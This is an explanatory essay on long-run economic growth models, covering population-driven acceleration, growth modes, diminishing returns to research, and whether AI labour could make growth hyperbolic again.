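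Allen's theory does not fit easily with a simple link between population and invention. In a Malthusian economy, a larger population lowers wages, which weakens the incentive to save labour. Population growth could therefore produce more potential inventors but give them less reason to invent machines.

Mokyr's work suggests a different conflict with Kremer. *Note on Technology and Critical Mass* (2005), lecture notes inspired by Mokyr's book *The Gifts of Athena*, describes modern growth as a change from negative to positive feedback. It counts Malthus's mechanism as negative feedback. In Kremer's model, the same mechanism helps accelerate total output because the extra people also produce ideas. The disagreement is over whether those extra people had a large enough effect on technology before 1800.

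### Replies from Christiano and Roodman

Christiano objects that a history of three exponential modes has more adjustable constants than Roodman's model, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. The more constants there are, the less likely any particular combination of their values was before anyone looked at the data. He also thinks people take the jump model seriously mainly because of "growth folklore", his term for historians' sense that farming and industry were sudden breaks. He argues that if Garfinkel distrusts guesses about ancient population, he should be wary of this impression too.

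Christiano says that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly. World output growth climbed gradually, from 0.3% a year around 1400 to 4.9% in 1950–1973, whereas a clean jump would have left two steady growth rates with a short transition between them. Both sides trust this part of the record most.

Garfinkel replied that a change in how growth works need not look like one exponential replacing another, particularly in world totals, since countries industrialized at different times. He also noted that the figures remain rough well after 1500. These are fair points, but they make his view harder to test, because a transition that can take several centuries and follow any path is compatible with almost any record of rising growth.

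They also disagreed about whether a long list of differences supports a jump. Garfinkel had listed seven, including energy, transport, education, institutions and attitudes to progress. Christiano argued that if all of these affect growth and change at different times, growth should rise gradually, so anyone defending the jump model has to explain why they changed together. Garfinkel answered that historians can observe that they changed within the same few centuries without knowing why, and that some probably caused others. He agreed with Christiano that coal cannot explain the faster growth between 1500 and 1800, because it mattered little before the nineteenth century. He thought earlier growth brought England to a tipping point, and fossil fuels mattered after that.

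On Britain, Christiano answered that a model of the whole world over thousands of years shouldn't be expected to predict which country will industrialize first. He thought random events could easily shift the date of the Industrial Revolution by about 500 years, so he would not be surprised if China had industrialized independently a few centuries later. Garfinkel doubted that China was on a path to industrializing. Its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, but he attributed this largely to new crops and wider trade. The estimates he cited show Chinese industry shrinking by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person falling by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the eighteenth-century growth looked temporary, but he still thought China had a good chance of innovating rapidly again within 500 years.

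Roodman accepts that growth may have come in episodes but objects that no simple theory explains them. Growth in his hyperbolic model depends on the current size of the economy, whereas growth in Hanson's modes depends only on the date. Roodman says that Hanson's sum of exponentials, taken literally, means that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago and took a long time to become large enough to notice.

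Hanson had sketched a partial answer. A new growth mode might be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy might make more attempts to find one. In either case the next jump would depend on the present state of the world, but neither idea can be used to predict how much faster the new mode should be. Garfinkel points to formal models of a single transition, such as one in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is good enough. These models explain how one jump could happen, but not why there would be a series of them.

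Roodman also questioned the contrast between population and institutions. Economists' measure of technology includes anything that affects how much a society produces from given inputs, so better laws and customs count as better technology. A larger population may contain more societies trying different arrangements, which others can copy. Garfinkel doubted that institutions and culture develop by accumulating ideas in this way. He offered a deliberately unfair test of Kremer's theory by imagining the world of 10,000 BCE with the population of 2020. The theory could then imply that hunter-gatherers would soon innovate faster than we do.

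Christiano is more sympathetic to the idea of a jump at the start of farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow. Found food stays roughly constant while grown food increases, so the total grows noticeably faster once farming supplies a large share of it. He suggests other apparent jumps may have similar causes, with a small group growing faster than the rest of the world until it is large enough to affect the total.

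### If the great innovations are finite

Another commenter on Garfinkel's essay proposed that the Industrial Revolution was the steep part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. On this view, only a limited number of innovations can transform an economy, people found most of them in the past 200 years, and growth will fade as the rest run out. The commenter noted that the economist Robert Gordon has also argued that growth will slow.

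Individual technologies often follow such a curve. The economic historian Anton Howes gave the example of the tractor, which brings huge gains to the first few hundred farms that adopt it, smaller gains to later ones, and no further gains once every farm has one. He explained that steady growth over the past two or three centuries consists of many of these curves, with new ones starting before the old ones flatten. Total growth therefore depends on how often innovations arrive, and a limit on the gains from each one does not imply a limit on their number.

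The slower growth since 1973 fits the S-curve view, but it also fits a mature growth mode, in which steady growth could continue for a long time before another jump. The two views differ on how many major innovations remain, which past growth rates cannot show. Under the S-curve view, AI could still cause a burst of growth. If AI systems found the remaining innovations faster than human researchers would, growth could rise for a while and then fade sooner.

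### What jumps would mean for AI

If history is a series of jumps, steady growth since 1960 is little evidence against another one. Garfinkel thinks that even someone fully convinced by the jump model should ask how likely growth, which has jumped twice, is to jump at least once more. He puts the probability above 50%, depending on prior assumptions, but below what a hyperbolic trend implies. However, his estimate covers a jump at any future time. With one jump every eight doublings and growth of 3% a year, the chance of a jump by 2100 is only about one in three. In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, AI Impacts similarly expects slower growth than a hyperbola gives while the present mode lasts, then possibly a much faster mode.

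Such a jump might come with little warning in the growth figures. In Hanson's illustration, a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous level in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the preceding two million years. Hanson suggested looking instead for something already growing at the new rate inside the old economy. He pointed to computer hardware, which had doubled every one to two years for decades, and to the possibility that computers would replace most human labour.

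In a slower version that Christiano describes, an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. It would add at least five percentage points to total growth by the time it makes up a tenth of output, and about ten points one or two years after that. Total growth looks like it rises suddenly, even though the automated part grows at a constant rate.

The jump model still weakens the argument that AI workers would restore a feedback that falling fertility broke. If institutions, energy and science caused the Industrial Revolution, and population had little to do with it, there may have been no strong feedback to restore. AI could create a new one, but growth in the centuries before 1960 would no longer be evidence that such a feedback has worked.

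Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that if better data ruled out a long acceleration, he would replace Roodman's projection with something like Hanson's, which also implies a good chance of explosive growth this century. He concedes that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, and he considers Hanson's extrapolation only a reasonable best guess. Growth might also have accelerated gradually in some periods and moved through separate modes in others.

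Karnofsky also uses economic history to answer people who demand exceptionally strong evidence for any forecast of transformative AI on the grounds that such AI would break a pattern of constant growth. Either a long acceleration or a series of jumps is enough to answer them, since growth was not constant in either case. He thinks his argument would be a bit weaker if it had to rely on jumps alone.

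## Did acceleration stop because output no longer raised population, or because ideas became harder to find?

Both explanations can be true. New ideas were probably getting harder to find long before growth stopped accelerating, but while extra output produced extra people, the number of potential inventors could rise fast enough to compensate. Once richer families had fewer children, the number no longer rose fast enough. According to *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, growth depends on how hard ideas are to find relative to how much effort people put into finding them. This account assumes that population drove much of the earlier growth, which Garfinkel and others who think growth rose in separate jumps doubt.

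### The link that broke

The demographic transition broke the last link in Kremer's loop, from more output to more people. Before it, humanity "spent the great gifts of science as rapidly as it got them" on increasing its numbers, as H. G. Wells wrote in a passage quoted by Mokyr (2017) in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*. During the transition, deaths fell, and births at first did not fall enough to offset this, so population grew enormously before its growth slowed.

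Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, which summarises the latest United Nations projections. In more than half of countries the average is below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. World output rose 4.6-fold between 1973 and 2019, while population only about doubled. In the simple Malthusian model, income per person stays fixed, so population would have risen 4.6-fold too.

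The loop depends on births even though richer societies spend more on research, because most of that spending pays for people, whose wages rise with everyone else's. If output per person doubles and a country spends the same share of output on research, it pays the same number of researchers twice as much.

Extra output can also buy education, which makes each researcher more productive. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains why education is unlikely to replace population growth. If each year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5%, a long education might double it, but the next generation starts from zero and gains no more than the last. For education alone to sustain growth, children whose parents had twice as much skill would have to learn twice as much per hour. Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

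### One equation for both kinds of growth

The semi-endogenous growth model uses Kremer's general research equation, here written in terms of the growth rate of technology (A):

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is research effort and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, Kremer's b, measures how much adding researchers raises technological growth, and β, his 1 − c, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, doubling the level of technology halves that growth if β is 1 and cuts it to an eighth if β is 3.

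Whether growth accelerates depends on what determines L. In Kremer's Malthusian economy, L rises with output, and his formula for the growth exponent becomes

B = λ − β × (land's share of output)

If λ is 1, growth is hyperbolic as long as β is below 1 divided by land's share. If land's share is a third, β must be below 3. If it is a tenth, and the rest goes to labour and to capital that grows with output, β need only be below 10. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for AI in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, growth accelerates if the feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

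After the demographic transition, L no longer depends on output. If it grows at a constant rate n, technological growth settles at the rate Kremer's model gives, which in this notation is

steady growth rate of A = λ × n ÷ β

At the steady rate, technology grows exponentially because extra effort exactly offsets extra difficulty. If technology grows faster than that, difficulty increases faster than effort and growth slows down, while if it grows more slowly, effort increases faster than difficulty and growth speeds up.

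If β is 3.1, close to the estimates for the US economy described below, λ is 1, and research effort grows 1% a year, then the steady growth rate of technology is 1 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.3% a year. At that rate, technology takes more than two centuries to double. The slowdown can be gradual. If technology starts out growing at 1% a year, its growth rate takes 28 years to fall halfway to the steady rate.

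Harder-to-find ideas could have ended the acceleration by themselves if land's share of output was large enough. With β at 3.1 and a land share of a third, B is about −0.03, so growth would not have accelerated even if population had kept pace with output. But Mokyr notes that land's share in Western countries is now minuscule. With the same β and a land share of a tenth, B is 0.69, and growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept pace with output. Diminishing returns of this size can therefore explain the break in a modern economy only if population also stopped keeping pace with output.

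Even if fertility had not fallen, the acceleration would eventually have stopped, because people can have only so many children. If population could never have grown faster than 3% a year, then with β at 3.1, technology growth would have settled at about 1% a year. The demographic transition ended the acceleration sooner and at a lower rate of growth.

### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on diminishing returns. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If ideas were not getting harder to find, this ratio would stay constant, and growth would rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

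Their clearest case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for over four decades, a steady 35% a year. By the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper measures new ideas in the US economy as a whole by growth in total factor productivity. They estimate research effort by dividing investment in research and other intellectual property by the earnings of male college graduates, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall, and the rise in effort accounts for the rest. If research productivity keeps falling at this rate,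 research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Research productivity falls even in economy-wide figures, which include growth from new technologies. People have kept inventing new technologies as older ones ran out of improvements, moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors, but this has not prevented the decline.

An estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. This is 3.4 for the whole economy in the working paper, where Jones uses about 3, and 0.2 for chips. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy only because research effort and technology both grew so quickly there.

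These estimates also imply how much a large increase in research would raise technology. If research effort rises to ten times its old path and stays there, technology in the model eventually reaches 10^(1/β) times its old path, again with λ at 1. The table applies this formula to the working paper's estimates. The ranges for crops come from two measures of research effort.

| Field | Estimated β | Eventual gain from ten times the research |
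|---|---|---|
| US economy | 3.4 | 2.0 times |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 100,000 times |
| Wheat yields | 3.7–6.8 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| Soybean yields | 3.8–6.3 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5–7.2 | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

The figure for chips shouldn't be taken literally because it leaves out physical limits. For the whole economy, ten times the research eventually doubles productivity, but the boost to growth is temporary. If productivity had been growing at 1.3% a year, its growth would jump to 13% and then fall halfway back in little more than two years. In the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), more intensive research also raises the level of output and can speed up growth for some time, but it does not change the long-run growth rate. A lasting acceleration requires research effort to keep growing faster, rather than increase once.

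The decline in research productivity may exaggerate how hard ideas have become to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that much of the decline came from the growth of the research profession. When the profession was small, the people best suited to research were the most likely to choose it. As it expanded, it took in people with less aptitude, so the average researcher would have produced less even if ideas had not become harder to find. They estimate from earnings data that average ability fell substantially. This effect ends when the profession stops expanding, so the permanent part of β would be lower than 3. It also wouldn't apply to copies of an AI system, because they would all be equally able.

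### How growth stayed near 2% a year

If population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of only 0.3%, US output per person should not have grown by 2% a year for so long. Jones breaks down growth since 1950 to show where the rest came from.

| Source of growth in US output per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More people working in research, as a share of the workforce | 0.7 |
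| More education per worker | 0.5 |
| Growth in the number of workers | 0.3 |
| Better allocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| More people in work, as a share of the population | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Only the 0.3 points from growth in the number of workers could continue indefinitely, and only if the number of workers keeps growing. That contribution is almost the same as the steady rate in the worked case, because Jones assumes a β of about 3 and a workforce growing 1% a year. The other four sources raise output but can't keep raising it forever. Average schooling rose by nearly a year per decade in the twentieth century, then levelled off among people born later. The share of Americans in work rose from about 55% to 62%, and it can't pass 100%. The gain from better allocation comes largely from less discrimination, which let more women and Black Americans enter the occupations they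 were best at, and it ends once the barriers are gone.

Once higher output no longer raised population, the rising share of people in research did the most to keep research effort growing. On Jones's figures, this share grew by about 2% a year, twice as fast as the workforce. The share can't exceed 100%, but if it started at 1% and grew 2% a year, it would take 230 years to get there. In practice, other work would compete for people long before then. Jones also sees room for more researchers in China and India and among women, whose talents the world has underused. Research effort could therefore grow faster than population for decades, though not permanently.

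Jones calls the breakdown a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. He had no direct measure of how much research drives growth, so he assumed a value and used it to calculate the growth in the research share. His estimate for allocation is also rough. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) instead uses measured research effort, which grew by 4.2% a year while the stock of ideas grew by 1.6%. These rates imply a β of about 2.6 and a somewhat larger role for research.

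This account does not fully explain Roodman's puzzle of why growth stayed so steady while population growth fell. Rising schooling and a rising research share could have offset the fall, but it is not obvious why they would have done so at almost exactly the right pace for 150 years.

### When the number of researchers stops growing

The United Nations now expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) describes a peak this century as likely, whereas a decade earlier the UN put the chance at about 30%. If the share of people doing research has also stopped rising by then, research effort will shrink with the population.

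The next table shows what the research equation implies, with β at 3.1, λ at 1 and technology initially growing 1% a year.

| Research effort | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Technology after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 0.55% | 0.43% | 1.8 times the starting level |
| Stays constant | 0.39% | 0.24% | 1.6 times |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.27% | 0.12% | 1.4 times |

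With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly, while with a shrinking number it approaches a ceiling. If research effort falls 1% a year forever, all future researchers achieve only what a constant workforce would have achieved in the first 100 years, so technology never rises more than about 58% above its starting level.

### Other explanations for the slowdown since the 1970s

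Several economists explain the slower productivity growth of the past fifty years differently. Their explanations mostly address this slowdown, not the earlier end of acceleration. They still matter for AI because they imply different results if research effort rises sharply.

Robert Gordon holds a version of the S-curve view, in which a few great inventions, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, cannot be repeated. According to Bloom and colleagues, he regards the faster US productivity growth of 1996–2004 as a blip and expects growth to return, at best, to the slower pace of 1973–1996. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) explain that, on such a view, computers would already have delivered most of their boost to productivity, and AI would be a further extension of computing, less able than earlier technologies to inspire other inventions. More research would then produce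 at most a short burst of growth. In the equation, this view means that β keeps rising as technology advances.

It is hard to tell from past data whether β is rising or is constant but high, since research productivity falls in both cases. Mokyr gives a reason to think β can also fall. Water power improved slowly for almost two thousand years, then rapidly in the eighteenth century, when engineers began to use careful experiments and mathematics. Before that, people often improved techniques by luck or trial and error, without knowing why they worked. If better knowledge can make research easier, the difficulty of the past fifty years need not continue. Mokyr concludes there is no technological reason for growth in living standards to slow.

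A second explanation is the shift towards services, which Mokyr puts at 70% to 80% of output in advanced economies. If productivity grows 3% a year in goods and 0.5% in services, overall growth is about 1.75% when each makes up half of the economy, but 1% when services reach 80%, although neither sector has slowed. The effect of more research then depends on where it goes. Jones suggests that β may be much higher in education and construction than in semiconductors. Ten times as much research on chips would do little for total growth unless better chips also made teaching, care and building more productive.

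Others blame the statistics. Mokyr argues that national accounts suit a "wheat-and-steel economy" and miss much of the gain from better products, free digital services and improved medicine. He cites DeLong's half-joking calculation that building a modern phone with 1957 technology would have cost $150 trillion. If official figures miss such gains, extra research could improve people's lives far more than measured growth suggests, and GDP might miss part of a boom caused by AI.

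Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has become worse, as Mokyr believes it has. US output per hour grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly in 1973–1995 than in 1947–1973. To account for the whole slowdown, statisticians would have had to miss that much more improvement each year than before, which is a lot, though not absurd. But mismeasurement cannot explain why growth fell below the hyperbolic trend. To match a growth exponent of 0.5, world output in 2019 would have had to grow over six percentage points faster than the official figures show. If statisticians missed that much growth every year, true output would more than triple relative to the official figure within twenty years.

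*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the view that ideas are harder to find. Using 45 years of data on all US firms that file patents, the researchers found no general decline in patents per unit of research, and the average rose. Firms that patented more still grew faster, by a fairly steady amount. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain.

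Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which discusses a 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, though the data are noisy enough that the rise might not be real. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, had tripled relative to spending. Yet the stock market valued the average patent less than before. The article concludes that inventors are doing as well as ever but that markets have become worse at rewarding them. It cites research in which productivity inside firms grew as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share.

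The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title might ask "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Fort and colleagues count patents, which have no fixed effect on productivity. If each patent adds the same absolute amount to technology, a steady number of patents per researcher still produces a falling percentage growth rate. Patent counts also depend on law and on companies' legal strategies. Fort and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that inventive activity has continued, but weaker evidence that β is low.

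If their explanation is right, a sharp rise in research effort would produce many more inventions, but less growth than past experience suggests until customers and competing firms could use those inventions. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may also be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. Firms could add many AI researchers to that work without raising productivity much.

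## Would AI labour restore the feedback from output to research effort?

In standard growth models, AI labour would restore this feedback if AI systems could do the work of researchers and other workers, and a richer economy could buy more of them. Scott Alexander made this argument in the 2019 essay that contained his doubling-time graph, and credited most of the essay's good ideas to Christiano. He argued that during the Industrial Revolution, people began to build machines faster than families could raise children. A tractor does the work of many farmhands without adding the inventors that a larger population would have included. Once extra output went into machines instead of people, the number of inventors grew more slowly than the economy.

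AI would again let society turn money into researchers. Alexander did not think AI had to be much smarter than people, as long as more money bought more computing power for research. He expected growth to become hyperbolic again and eventually hit some other bottleneck.

### Labour that output can buy

In 2021, Davidson put the same idea in terms of growth theory. He calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of each year's output in new machines and buildings. Labour was accumulable until the demographic transition. After that, he argues, the feedback through capital and technology alone was too weak to overcome diminishing returns to research.

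Davidson then imagines robots that can do any job for less than a human worker costs. Total labour becomes the number of people plus the number of robots, and investment can increase the number of robots, so labour is accumulable again. He notes that other changes might have the same effect, such as artificial wombs, computer emulations of human brains, or everyone deciding to have as many children as possible.

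Robots can also be counted as capital. An economy that keeps adding laptops eventually runs out of people to use them, so each new laptop adds less output. If AI systems replace both the laptop and its user, further investment keeps raising output. Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. When the elasticity between capital and labour is above 1, enough capital can replace any worker. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, puts this elasticity at no more than 1 today.

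### Human and AI researchers in the same model

The research equation from the previous section shows what changes when output can buy researchers. The calculation here assumes that β is 3.1, λ is 1, land's share of output is a tenth, and a fixed share of the workforce does research. Each 1% improvement in technology makes the next one about 3.1% harder. Whether growth speeds up depends on how much the same improvement increases research effort.

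| Who does the work | Extra research effort after a 1% improvement | Effect on the growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|
| People, while output still raised population | 10% | rises by about 7% |
| People, once output no longer raises population | none | falls by about 3% |
| AI does research, people produce everything else | 1% to 2% | falls by 1% to 2% |
| AI does research and production | 10% | rises by about 7% |

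The 10% comes from the small share of land. Better technology raises output, which pays for more workers, who produce still more output, until the shortage of land stops the process. The first and last rows are identical because the equations include the number of workers but not whether they were born or manufactured.

In the third row, people can spend output on AI researchers but not on AI workers for the rest of the economy. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by only 1% to 2%, depending on how much extra machinery people buy. Research effort rises by the same percentage, which isn't enough to make up for the greater difficulty of improving technology further.

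If technology is growing 1% a year when AI takes over both kinds of work, the rule given earlier implies that output becomes infinite in 14 to 15 years. With a constant number of human researchers, the growth rate instead halves in 32 years. The 14-year figure is too short for a real economy, because in this model the AI workforce expands as soon as output does, with no delay for building chips, power stations or robots.

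### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek reach similar conclusions by automating each part of the economy separately. If machines can replace people perfectly in production, then

output = A × machines + B × workers

where A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose that A is a half and that people invest 60% of output in more machines. The number of machines then grows 30% a year, before wear and tear, and output soon grows at nearly the same rate. That is close to the threshold for explosive growth, without any improvement in technology. If A also rises steadily, growth keeps accelerating. It still never reaches infinity at a finite date, because technology in this case improves at its own pace and does not respond to output.

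Scarce natural resources would slow this process. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at less than 5%. If the share were 5% and production were automated, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology in the long run, compared with about 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. Technological growth of 1% a year would then produce output growth of 20% a year.

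They also argue that AI labour need not be cheap when it first becomes possible. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs $1 million a year to run, while wages are $50,000 and rise 2% a year. The machine becomes worth using after about 150 years even if its cost never falls. A falling cost would bring that date forward, but rising wages alone should eventually make such machines profitable if they are possible at all.

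Automating research alone has a weaker effect. Output now funds the researchers, but the number of people still limits production. Growth is then hyperbolic only if λ is greater than β, and Trammell and Korinek take λ ÷ β to be about a third, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third to half of the population growth rate. If population grows 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

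Growth could still speed up temporarily. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. A temporary speed-up could have a permanent effect if it produced machines that could automate the rest of the economy.

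They give several reasons why λ ÷ β might be higher for AI than for people. A larger budget can buy one large, well-connected system instead of many separate brains. It can also buy copies of the best available researcher. Removing the fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu found raises the estimated ratio from a third to three-fifths, which is still below 1. For computer chips, the ratio is about 5. But in some models of innovation, automating research may not raise growth at all, because faster progress can make each invention obsolete sooner, so firms earn less from inventing.

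When machines can do part of both production and research, growth is hyperbolic if

ξ ÷ (1 − α) > β

Here α measures how strongly output depends on capital, and ξ measures how strongly research depends on it. Capital includes any AI that replaces people. The table shows the value of ξ needed when β is 3.1.

| α, capital's weight in production | ξ, capital's weight in research, must exceed |
|---|---|
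| 0.4 (roughly today's level) | 1.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 |

If doubling all research inputs at most doubles research effort, ξ cannot exceed 1, which rules out the first row. When natural resources are the only input that output cannot buy, as in the last row, machines need to do only a modest part of research. Trammell and Korinek note that Kremer's population model has the same form, with people in place of capital. Land was the main input that output could not buy in Kremer's preindustrial economy, while in a modern economy it is human labour.

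### A condition for hyperbolic growth

Trammell and Korinek's equations contain a single level of technology. Davidson and colleagues separate AI software and computer hardware from other technology, because research in these fields meets very different diminishing returns and progress in one can help the others. Growth in their model is hyperbolic if

f_Y + f_S ÷ β_S + f_H ÷ β_H + f_A ÷ [(1 − α) × β_A] > 1

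| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of the work in producing goods and services that AI does | varies |
| f_S | Share of AI software research that AI does | varies |
| f_H | Share of computer hardware research that AI does | varies |
| f_A | Share of all other research that AI does | varies |
| β_S | Diminishing returns to software research | 1 |
| β_H | Diminishing returns to hardware research | 0.2 |
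| β_A | Diminishing returns to all other research | 3.1 |
| 1 − α | Labour's share of output | about 0.6 |

Suppose the economy's total AI labour rises by 1%. This total depends on how many chips there are, how powerful they are and how efficiently the software uses them. If AI does a share f_S of software research, effort there rises by f_S per cent, which eventually makes software f_S ÷ β_S per cent more efficient. By the same reasoning, chips eventually become f_H ÷ β_H per cent more powerful. Both improvements add to AI labour directly, even if spending on chips stays the same.

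The other two terms work through output. More AI labour in production raises output by f_Y per cent once ordinary capital has caught up, and people can spend some of the gain on chips. More AI labour in other research raises total factor productivity by f_A ÷ β_A per cent. Dividing that by labour's share gives the rise in output, including the effect of the extra machines and buildings that follow from higher productivity.

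The four terms add up to the further increase in AI labour that the first 1% increase eventually generates. If the total is 0.5, the next rounds add 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the process dies out. If the total is above 1, each round adds more than the one before. Davidson and colleagues call growth "explosive" whenever the total exceeds 1, which is a different definition from growth above 30% a year.

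The next table applies the condition to four levels of automation.

| Level of automation | Production | Software research | Hardware research | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13% everywhere | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| All software research, nothing else | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

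Without automation, technology can still improve, but growth in human research effort limits its long-run pace. Semi-endogenous models describe the modern economy this way. Equal automation everywhere reaches the threshold at about 13.3%, so 13% falls just short. This percentage is low because hardware supplies two-thirds of the total in that row. Automating a fifth of hardware research would be enough to reach the threshold by itself, whereas automating all research outside software and hardware would contribute only 0.54.

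Automating all software research and nothing else puts the economy exactly on the threshold, where each increase in AI labour generates another of the same size and growth neither accelerates nor fades. Adding 5% automation elsewhere raises the total to 1.33, above the threshold of 1. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, this combination leads to a singularity within six years. That timing is best read as a sign of how quickly growth accelerates before some limit outside the model takes effect.

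The condition weights each activity by the share of its work that AI does. This is optimistic if the tasks left to humans hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI automates tasks fast enough.

### How much depends on software and hardware

Full automation of software research contributes 1 ÷ β_S to the total, a ratio often called the returns to software research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates this ratio by comparing two growth rates. AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient at fixed tasks each year, while research staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which gives returns of 1.07. The 95% range is wide, from 0.45 to 2.52, because estimates of efficiency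 growth vary so much.

Staff numbers are an incomplete measure of research effort because AI companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts both. It assumes that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives returns of exactly 1, the same as in Davidson and colleagues' calibration.

The table below combines full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere. It uses Tadepalli's own estimates and others that Tadepalli collected from earlier work. The last column repeats the calculation with much steeper diminishing returns in hardware.

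| Basis of the estimate | Returns to software research | Total with β_H = 0.2 | Total with β_H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end of range | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Tadepalli, central estimate | 1.07 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Computer vision (two estimates) | 1.20 to 1.26 | 1.53 to 1.59 | 1.33 to 1.39 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 2.22 | 2.02 |

All the central estimates pass the test when β_H is 0.2, but the chess estimate falls slightly short when β_H is 1. Hyperbolic growth is therefore a reasonable but uncertain reading of the evidence if AI can do all software research.

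Close to the threshold, it would also take years to tell which side the economy was on. Suppose AI does all software research, the stock of chips is fixed, and software efficiency doubles in the first year. If β_S is 0.9, the growth rate doubles in about seven years and the curve reaches infinity in about 14. If β_S is 1.1, growth never accelerates, and its rate halves in about 14 years. If β_S is 0.5, further from the threshold, the curve reaches infinity in only three years.

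Hardware matters most when automation is spread evenly. Raising β_H from 0.2 to 1 raises the level of automation needed everywhere from 13% to 28%. There are good reasons to think 0.2 is too low. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate assumes chip research has gained nothing from progress in other industries. Earlier chips also helped engineers design later ones, which a measure of research effort based on human researchers leaves out.

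The size of this error depends on how useful the design tools were. Chip performance improved about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew about 7% a year, which gives a β_H of 0.2. If design tools supplied a tenth of research effort and improved as fast as the chips did, effective effort grew by nearly 10% a year. β_H would then be 0.28, and the threshold for equal automation would rise to about 16%. This also helps explain why, if a low level of automation in hardware is enough for hyperbolic growth, decades of computer-aided chip design did not produce it.

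### Whether the argument needs the ancient trend

The condition doesn't rely on ancient data, since estimates of β come from modern research records and labour's share comes from national accounts. This fits Karnofsky's point that the theoretical case would survive without the ancient trend. Davidson made a similar case in 2021 with models that economists had designed for the twentieth century. When he changed only how well capital can replace labour, the models typically predicted explosive growth.

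The argument also does not require the demographic transition to fully explain why growth stopped accelerating. If ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, the high value of β_A already reflects that. The models then show whether AI labour could grow fast enough to compensate.

But without the ancient trend, defenders of the forecasts lose their only long-running historical example of such a loop. Modern estimates come from economies in which human research effort grew a few per cent a year, or from AI companies over a few years of fast hiring. Applying them to AI researchers assumes that the same relationship holds for a far larger and very different workforce. Kremer's evidence on population and technology, if trusted, would make that assumption more believable, while Garfinkel's view that institutions and energy drove the Industrial Revolution makes it less believable.

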